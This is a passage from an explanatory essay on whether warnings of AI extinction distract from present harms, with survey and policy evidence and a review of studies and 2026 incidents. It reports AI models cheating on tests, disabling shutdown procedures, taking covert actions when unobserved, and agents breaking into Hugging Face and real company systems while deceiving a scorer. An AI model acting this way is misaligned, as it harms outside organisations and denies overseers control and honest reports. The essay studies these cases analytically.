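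### The links in the argument

To be sound, the argument needs talk of extinction to cause something that in turn leaves present harms neglected. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it with four supposed effects of such talk:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate the discussion of policy and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
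4. Political leaders aim their laws at AI that does not exist yet.

Another premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found most of the causal links unsupported.

Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rich companies have also dominated policy discussions in industries where nobody mentioned extinction. AI companies don't consistently steer the conversation towards the future, either. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called his own company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took it offline. On the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed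 several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

California is now a weaker example, because in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. His reason for vetoing the earlier bill also supports the opposing view more than Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, which is the distraction argument applied to a single law.

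Most of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues found missing would be hard to collect, because nobody can observe a 2023 in which ChatGPT appeared and no one mentioned extinction. Their analysis shows that people have asserted the distraction argument far more confidently than they had grounds to, but not that the argument is false. They concede that some distraction is possible, and that different views of the risk may call for different work. Removing bias and abuse from training data, for example, might do little against a system that escapes control.

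### What readers of alarming headlines said

Researchers can test one part of the distraction argument, that alarming stories about the future make people care less about the present, by showing such stories to some people and comparing their answers with other people's. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, run in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

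Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk, the second read five about its immediate harms, and the third read five about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

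Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance that the outcome would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added the likelihood and impact questions after the first study because they realised that the capability question conflated the two.

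The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. This table gives the evidence on distraction, which is the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harm. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests.

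| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas the distraction argument implies decreases, though only the change in the first study is statistically clear. In all four groups of the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

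The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which only just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third study. But half of the participants in the second study were British and all those in the third were American, so the third study could not have detected an effect that occurred mainly among British readers. The published figures also imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the third study's impact result, so the true effect among Americans could be anything from a drop of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. The simple average of the two studies is a drop of about 0.16 points, which is small and could be due to chance.

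Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore slightly overstates their results. In the text, they accurately conclude that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

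Ratings are also a weak test, because a participant can give every risk a ten, while people with limited money or time have to choose among risks. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones. Few people can really think that human extinction would matter about as much as biased software, so the impact scale was probably too crude to measure how bad they thought each outcome would be.

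More importantly, the control group read nothing, so comparing it with the group that read about catastrophe shows only the effect of adding five alarming stories to a person's day. Gebru and Jecker were complaining mostly about stories of distant risk displacing stories of present harm. An editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about an algorithm that wrongly cut off people's benefits, and readers who never see that story can't become concerned about it.

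The third study comes closest to a replication, since it repeated the earlier measures on new people. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, still described the question as contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

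### Whether people run out of worry

Psychologists had studied the same idea long before ChatGPT. In 2006 Elke Weber popularised the term "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people who become more worried about one danger become less worried about others. One of her examples was a group of Argentine farmers who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and others found that people paid less attention to climate change while paying more to Covid, but their worry about climate change did not fall in the same way. If anything, people who grew more worried about one tended to grow more worried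 about the other.

Sisco's distinction between worry and attention helps interpret the AI results. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, and their results agree with the pandemic research. The distraction argument is mainly about attention, which the pandemic research did find to be limited. But a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects. Two dangers from the same technology may share attention more easily, since a reader who starts following AI because of a story about extinction may go on to read about deepfakes.

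### Fear appeals and false alarms

In a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 58 per cent of the time, someone who had received such a message would respond more strongly than someone who had received a mild one or none. The analysis combined 248 samples, most of them from health research, with more than 27,000 participants in total. It found no conditions in which frightening messages reliably backfired, although people who call warnings fear-mongering often assume that frightening an audience paralyses it or makes it stop listening.

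The messages worked about twice as well when they also assured people that they could do something about the danger. They were also better at encouraging one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than actions people have to repeat. A warning about superintelligence seldom offers ordinary readers a one-time action that would protect them, so the average effect in health research probably overstates what such a warning can achieve.

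Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a similar conclusion about AI after testing messages on 1,063 people. They report that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they are better placed to say which messages work than whether the public ought to be alarmed. If they are right, warnings of extinction are less likely to distract the general public from other concerns. They could still distract ministers and donors, who can spend money without a mass movement behind them.

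Frightening people about a danger that does not appear may also make them react less to later warnings. In laboratory experiments that Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people who had braced themselves for an electric shock that never came reacted less to the next threat. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found signs of the same effect in records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, and an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

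Later research suggests the effect is smaller. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to use a forecast to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Many false alarms made participants somewhat less willing to follow the advice, but moderately reducing false alarms helped little. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions more.

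People know by the next morning whether a forecast tornado came, but a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe within decades may never clearly fail. That keeps it from looking like a false alarm, but also makes it hard for anyone to earn trust by being right. A prediction of catastrophe by 2027 is much more like a tornado warning because it can soon be checked. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that people who give such dates should also give the probability, so that they don't seem to have promised a disaster if none has happened by 2028.

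### Money, laws and who gets heard

For evidence about institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked at what had happened to work on present harms after extinction became front-page news that spring.

Attention to present harms seemed to have suffered little. Google searches for most of the best-known critics of those harms, and for the organisations they work with, held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the general rise of interest in AI, and most of his estimates of that effect were close to zero. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in copyright seemed to fall a little, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League,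 which campaigns against biased software, seemed to rise by about as much. He admitted that the method was weak, because something else could have driven both trends.

His funding figures are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, and two recipients are a small sample. Larger grants also don't show that the field kept its share of funding. If money for present harms had doubled while money for preventing extinction grew tenfold, a supporter of the distraction argument could still object that donors had the wrong priorities.

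Whether talk of catastrophe takes staff away from present harms depends on whether the government hires more people or moves the ones it has. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff, all working on present harms. If the government hires 50 more because of such talk, and 40 of the regulator's staff then work on catastrophic risks, 110 are left for present harms and both causes have gained. If the government hires nobody and moves 40 people across, only 60 are left. The distraction argument is right only in the second case, and we can't learn from a survey of newspaper readers which case applies in a given country.

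President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. By contrast, Britain's AI Safety Summit that November devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

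A clearer case of narrowing came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those who make the distraction argument can fairly cite this, though the institute's new priorities included the present harms of fraud and child abuse images, along with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In the United States, both causes lost ground when President Trump, on his first day back in office in January 2025, revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on discrimination and its reporting rules for the most powerful models.

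The complaint about who gets heard is harder to test with budgets, because a government could double its spending on present harms and still take all its advice from executives. Lazar and colleagues wanted under-represented groups to help decide what future AI should be like, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like" systems. They were not trying to keep distant AI off the agenda, and some of those who warn of extinction might welcome a public debate about whether people want such systems.

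### Work that serves both concerns

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that researchers had drawn the line between near-term and long-term concerns too sharply. Methods that make a system's decisions easier to understand can help a person refused a loan today and an engineer checking a far more capable system later. Rules and institutions also last, so how governments handle today's AI affects what they can do about later systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argued that the definition of AI safety as an academic field should not sharply separate catastrophic harms from others.

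Price and Connelly thought present harms can leave a society less able to deal with later threats. A year earlier, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had argued that existing systems could make other existential risks worse in this way, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Jecker and colleagues give the example of misinformation, which can weaken support for climate policy and help an epidemic spread. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the danger arises this way, and the 2022 paper calls itself only a first step. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from a machine escaping control would still want to spend most of the money on something other than present harms.

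In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher offered a more political remedy, advising people to separate two disputes that usually get mixed up: how serious a particular risk is, and whose interests the talk about it serves. They warned that if the two sides keep fighting over the politics, governments may end up controlling neither kind of risk.

Independent auditing is perhaps the most promising measure against both present harms and distant risks. Brauner and Chan point out in TIME that auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and could in future look for systems that subvert human control. These tasks need different skills, so even if a law requires audits, someone must decide what the auditors look for. Requiring human oversight of critical decisions can also serve both purposes, but leaves a similar choice about what the overseers look for.

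Some proposals do conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of models that anyone may download. Restricting their release makes sense to someone who fears that an AI could spread across the internet beyond human control, but it also makes the models harder for outsiders to examine and may strengthen the largest companies. DAIR demands that companies document and disclose how they build their models, but people who fear catastrophe may not want those details to reach every competitor and hostile government. Companies could instead disclose them confidentially to a regulator, which would partly address both concerns but leave out the independent researchers who have found many of the present harms.

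Time and expertise are also limited. Richards and colleagues observe that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers who have to answer questionnaires about extinction may spend less time on more pressing questions. A legislature with time for one AI bill this session may have to choose between regulating biased hiring software and securing the most powerful models. Grunewald thought arguing about distraction would not settle such choices, because people who disagree about the size of the risks will also disagree about what counts as a distraction.

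## What AI systems have done, and whether early research helped

Disputes about priorities depend on how large the danger is, and people can now compare some of the warnings' predictions with what AI systems have done. The CSIS essay called the existential threat nonsense with no basis in fact. Ng argued separately that nobody could do productive work on the problem so early. Both claims were hard to check in 2015, when researchers had few capable systems to observe.

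### Following the wording and missing the purpose

Wiener, in his bottle factory example, and Russell, in his argument about incomplete objectives, both predicted that a machine might satisfy the wording of an instruction but defeat its purpose. Simple programs were already doing this in 2016, when OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

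*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 study by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, looked for the same fault in language models that write software. The researchers took programming tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written description of the program. A model could pass only by departing from the description, for example by rewriting the tests or making the program give special answers to them. This meant the researchers did not have to judge whether an odd solution was a trick or an honest mistake.

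On one set of tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. The rate depended heavily on the set-up. On short problems, stricter instructions cut the model's cheating from over 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. They helped much less on the larger projects, but giving the model the option to stop and ask a person for help cut cheating there from 54 to 9 per cent. Some of the cheating may also reflect real ambiguity, since a human programmer told to make every test pass might change the program to suit a faulty test. The study is good evidence that Wiener's fault is common in current models and that developers can reduce it.

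### Shutdown and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. These behaviors would arise without being programmed because they help achieve almost any goal, a tendency researchers now call instrumental convergence.

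LeCun has long rejected this kind of prediction. Russell quotes him as saying that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a machine doesn't need such an instinct to have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models would resist being shut down in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave thirteen models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown procedure and carried on. One model still interfered 97 per cent of the time in a version where the researchers explicitly told the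 models to allow the shutdown. Other models rarely or never interfered.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had interfered with the shutdown because the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. When they repeated an early version of the experiment and stated that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the models they tried complied. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own, and some models still interfered.

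These results support Omohundro's conclusion better than his explanation. He imagined a system reasoning that survival would help it achieve its goal. But developers reward models during training for finishing tasks, so a model may just have learned to get around obstacles, including a shutdown notice. The difference might not matter to someone trying to switch off a much more capable system, but it matters for prevention because developers can change what they reward.

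### Systems that recognise a test

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system might behave well while it was weak and people were watching, then change its behaviour once it was strong enough. If so, passing a safety test would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly in an exam on purpose. The researchers trained o3 to read and reason about written rules against deception before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test not used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

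The models' written reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. When Schoen and colleagues manipulated these statements, the models took fewer covert actions if the reasoning described the situation as a test, and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, though nobody knows how much.

This finding is milder than the one Bostrom feared. A system can behave better during a test without plotting anything, just as learner drivers are more careful with an examiner in the car. But the practical difficulty is the same, since good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

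### The break-in at Hugging Face

Laboratory studies use invented situations, so sceptics can reasonably ask whether models do such things elsewhere. In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone on its own task in a closed environment. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regard what followed as the first real-world case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

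The most detailed independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

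The test helped to cause this. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break in the way the instructions require, so many agents had a task much like those in *ImpossibleBench*. Early reports, including *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that the agents were looking for hidden answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could make a forbidden solution look legitimate. These agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that they expected to read the record of their work, but OpenAI was not using one.

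The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Occasionally an agent acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

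Russell quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that it might understand and carry on anyway, because its objective didn't take those problems into account. The agents in July came nowhere near subverting society, but they did recognise that their actions were wrong and usually continued.

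Omohundro's prediction about resources also partly fits. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as more broadly interested in credentials or shared computing infrastructure. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

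Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. Several of them had concluded that they could no longer pass their own task. This behaviour is compatible with Russell's view that survival matters to a machine only as a means to an end, but it is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a machine that wants above all to stay alive.

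### A warning that came first

OpenAI had some warning that its agents could become hard to control. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and in late June some gained administrator access to an internal software store. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations, addressed the weakness, replaced the store with a clean copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

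In a 2019 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction. He presumed that people would learn from the small failures and "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". His first prediction looks right. The events of early July fit the second less well, because OpenAI saw a problem, stopped, made a repair and then ran into something worse. That sequence is also a difficulty for anyone who relies on later intervention. OpenAI did respond more strongly afterwards, with pauses in training and a shelved release.

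Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their investigation. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The rest ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI redacted some information about its training. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done greater harm in other circumstances, two of the most important questions for forecasting a catastrophe.

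### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed it.

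In each case, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. The three models responded differently.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database at a real company | Continued in all four runs |
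| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a real company's application | Stopped once it had concluded that the company was real |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic is judging its own product, although it said it was discussing an outside review with METR. Its explanation is most convincing for the internal research model and least convincing for Opus 4.7, whose reasoning identified the system as real in all four runs. Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

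Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is reassuring only if few people run such agents, because even a rare failure happens regularly when companies run millions of agents. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, since the models were taking hacking tests without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

Mythos 5 behaved worse because it believed it was in a test, which complicates Bostrom's worry about systems that behave well in tests and badly outside them. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that nothing around it was real. A developer who teaches models to treat suspicious situations as simulations could make such accidents more likely.

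### Whether the tests were to blame

Many critics think the July incident is a lesson about careless testing. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that the OpenAI agent had "not gone rogue", because somebody had asked it to do something and it had found a way to cheat. Two other specialists criticised how the test environment was isolated, and one of them, Stephen Casper of Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had only recently begun to monitor agents' whole sequences of actions. OpenAI later said its models had also reached accounts on four other services. A Georgetown researcher says "the front door was left open" in several of these cases, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

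In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stresses that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that might have prevented the attack. He says the system had no motive of its own and was "just trying to cheat on a test". But he calls the incident a wake-up call and expects more like it, because no company has yet built safeguards that nobody can get past.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a political version of the criticism in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions risk preparing the company's defence for it. People decided to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, turn off safeguards and restart after an outage.

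None of this makes the warnings fictional. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked it when their instructions allowed only one specified way to solve the task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean malice. In Wiener's example, the factory owner also gave a careless order, and the danger came from what a capable machine did with it.

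Platformer called it ridiculous to dismiss the episode as a marketing stunt, as some people had, pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with the police involved. The attack surprised specialists less than it surprised the public. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that people in the industry had long expected something like it and still did not know how to prevent it. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, says that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

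### How far this is from a catastrophe

The incidents show that AI agents can take harmful actions that nobody authorised, and that those actions can affect real organisations. They are much weaker evidence that today's systems want power. Nearly all the agents' recorded reasons concerned a test score. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some simply noted that their passwords had stopped working, then waited.

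The known damage was also small. Hugging Face said that the intruders had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and it found no sign that they had altered its public models. Most of the agents had already stopped running by the time it locked out the remaining ones on 13 July. To threaten everyone, an AI would have to keep operating after people tried to stop it and overcome the dependence on human labour that Richards and colleagues describe. The events in July did not come close to testing either ability.

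A sceptic can therefore still reasonably reject the forecast of extinction, but can no longer say that the behaviour it assumes exists only in stories. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to change how the models behave, which is the kind of work Ng thought nobody could usefully begin in 2015.

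### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A second program learned from these choices to give every clip a score, and the robot's program then practised to earn high scores. If two clips have scores a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

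e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b),

so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73 per cent chance. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the researchers taught the robot to do a backflip. None of them had to write down what a good backflip is.

Researchers at Google posted their paper on the transformer on the same day, 12 June, so Christiano and colleagues can't have designed their method for the language models that followed. It still worked on them, because people can compare two written answers much as they compare two clips. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a smaller version trained this way to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

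The 2017 paper produced a useful tool but did not solve alignment. Nearly every large developer has since used some form of its training method to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A known weakness of the method is that it rewards whatever people approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it partly blamed the way it had used their ratings. The Claude models involved in the incidents of 2026 had all received safety training, and the incidents still happened.

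### Problems named in 2016

A year earlier, Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and three other researchers had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set aside superintelligence and asked how an ordinary machine, such as an office cleaning robot, might cause accidents. They described five problems, each with a recognisable counterpart in 2026.

| Problem | Cleaning robot in 2016 | Counterpart in 2026 |
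|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase to clean faster | Agents break into an outside company to pass a test |
| Reward hacking | Covers up dirt so that it sees none | Agents try to tamper with their scoring |
| Oversight of more work than people can check | Can't ask its owner about every object | Investigators have to let an AI model read the records |
| Unsafe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Agents' experiments crash their own runs |
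| Unfamiliar conditions | Uses office habits in a factory | Mythos 5 treats the real internet as a simulation |

Predictions are easy to match to events afterwards, and categories as broad as "side effects" would fit many accidents. Reward hacking is a more impressive case because the paper described it specifically and suggested that developers could catch it by leaving an exploitable weakness in place and watching whether the system used it. *ImpossibleBench* works on nearly the same principle.

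Ten years after the paper named the problem, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world still could not stop their agents from trying to hack their reward. This supports the premise that a protection may take many years to develop. It is also a reason to be less optimistic about starting early, since a decade's notice was not enough.

### Theory that has found little use

Other researchers tried to solve the problem in theory before anyone had built such a system. *Corrigibility* (2015), written mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, examined how to design an agent that would let people switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that chooses whatever action scores highest on a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. If finishing its task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the agent has a reason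 to stop anyone from switching it off.

One remedy was to raise the value of shutting down by the amount the agent would lose from it. Here that amount is 10, so both outcomes are worth the same and the agent gains nothing by protecting itself. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it might let the button break or build a second machine without one. Soares and colleagues found none of the proposals they examined satisfactory.

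This work has had little practical use in eleven years, which seems to support Littman's claim that nobody could design an airbag before the car. Today's language models do not contain a written utility function to which an engineer could add 10. MIRI reported in 2020 that a later research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and by 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to warning policymakers and the public. The theory did make clear what people should want from a machine with an off switch, and Palisade's experiment tests for something close to that. The theory could become more useful if developers build systems with explicit goals.

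### Ng's claim in the light of this record

Ng was right that the algorithms would change, and he had good reason to doubt work that depended on knowing them, but he was wrong to conclude that no productive work was possible. The 2017 method required only that people could tell better behaviour from worse, and the 2016 paper applied to any machine that learns from rewards, so both were still useful after the transformer arrived. Researchers could also test their ideas on the simple systems they already had. The corrigibility paper assumed much more about the machine's design, and no such machine was available for experiments.

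Three examples are too few to show how often early research succeeds, especially since two of them are famous because they succeeded. It is also unclear how much time the successes saved. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to make its language models follow instructions, and its engineers might have found a similar method within a year or two of needing one. In that case, the early research saved less time than the five years between the paper and ChatGPT.

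Preference learning also had a drawback that few people discussed in 2017. It made language models pleasant and useful, which helped to turn them into products, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into building more capable ones. Christiano argued in 2023 that people would soon have found other ways to make the models useful, so the research had hastened dangerous AI less than its critics supposed. Several early safety researchers also helped to lead the race to build more capable models. Amodei and Olah helped to found Anthropic, and John Schulman, who also worked on the 2016 paper, co-founded OpenAI.

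Advocates of early research therefore have to account for its effect on the danger as well as on the protection. If a project brings both the protection and the dangerous system two years closer, the protection is as likely to be late as before. Nobody has measured either effect for preference learning, and people who agree about the rest of its history still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

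## Limits on AI research and use set before the harm

Early research can also speed up the development of dangerous systems, so many people who warn of distant risks also ask for limits to delay those systems while safety work catches up. "Limits on AI" can mean very different rules, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another.

### What a limit can bind

A limit can apply to a line of research, a training run, the release of a finished system or a particular use. A government that acts early in this sequence can prevent more dangers, but it also stops more harmless work. If it bans only one use, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, companies can still build the same system and sell it for other purposes. A ban on uses would also not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

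Some limits are absolute. Others are conditional, meaning the rule is fixed in advance but takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event.

| What the limit binds | Example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Line of research | Proposed ban on developing superintelligence (2025) | At once, until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Training run | Proposed pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4 (2023) | At once, for at least six months |
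| Further development | OpenAI's rule for "Critical" capabilities | When a model reaches the threshold |
| Release | OpenAI's rule for "High" capabilities | When a model reaches the threshold, until safeguards are good enough |
| Use | The EU's ban on social scoring | Always |

The proposed ban on superintelligence and OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities place the burden of proof on opposite sides. The ban would stop developers from building superintelligence until enough people were convinced it was safe, while OpenAI's rule lets them continue until a test reveals the danger. If no test can settle the matter, the ban would never end and OpenAI's limit would never take effect, so the choice between them matters most when the evidence is poor.

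### How a conditional limit works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the most detailed conditional limits in use. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote it for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

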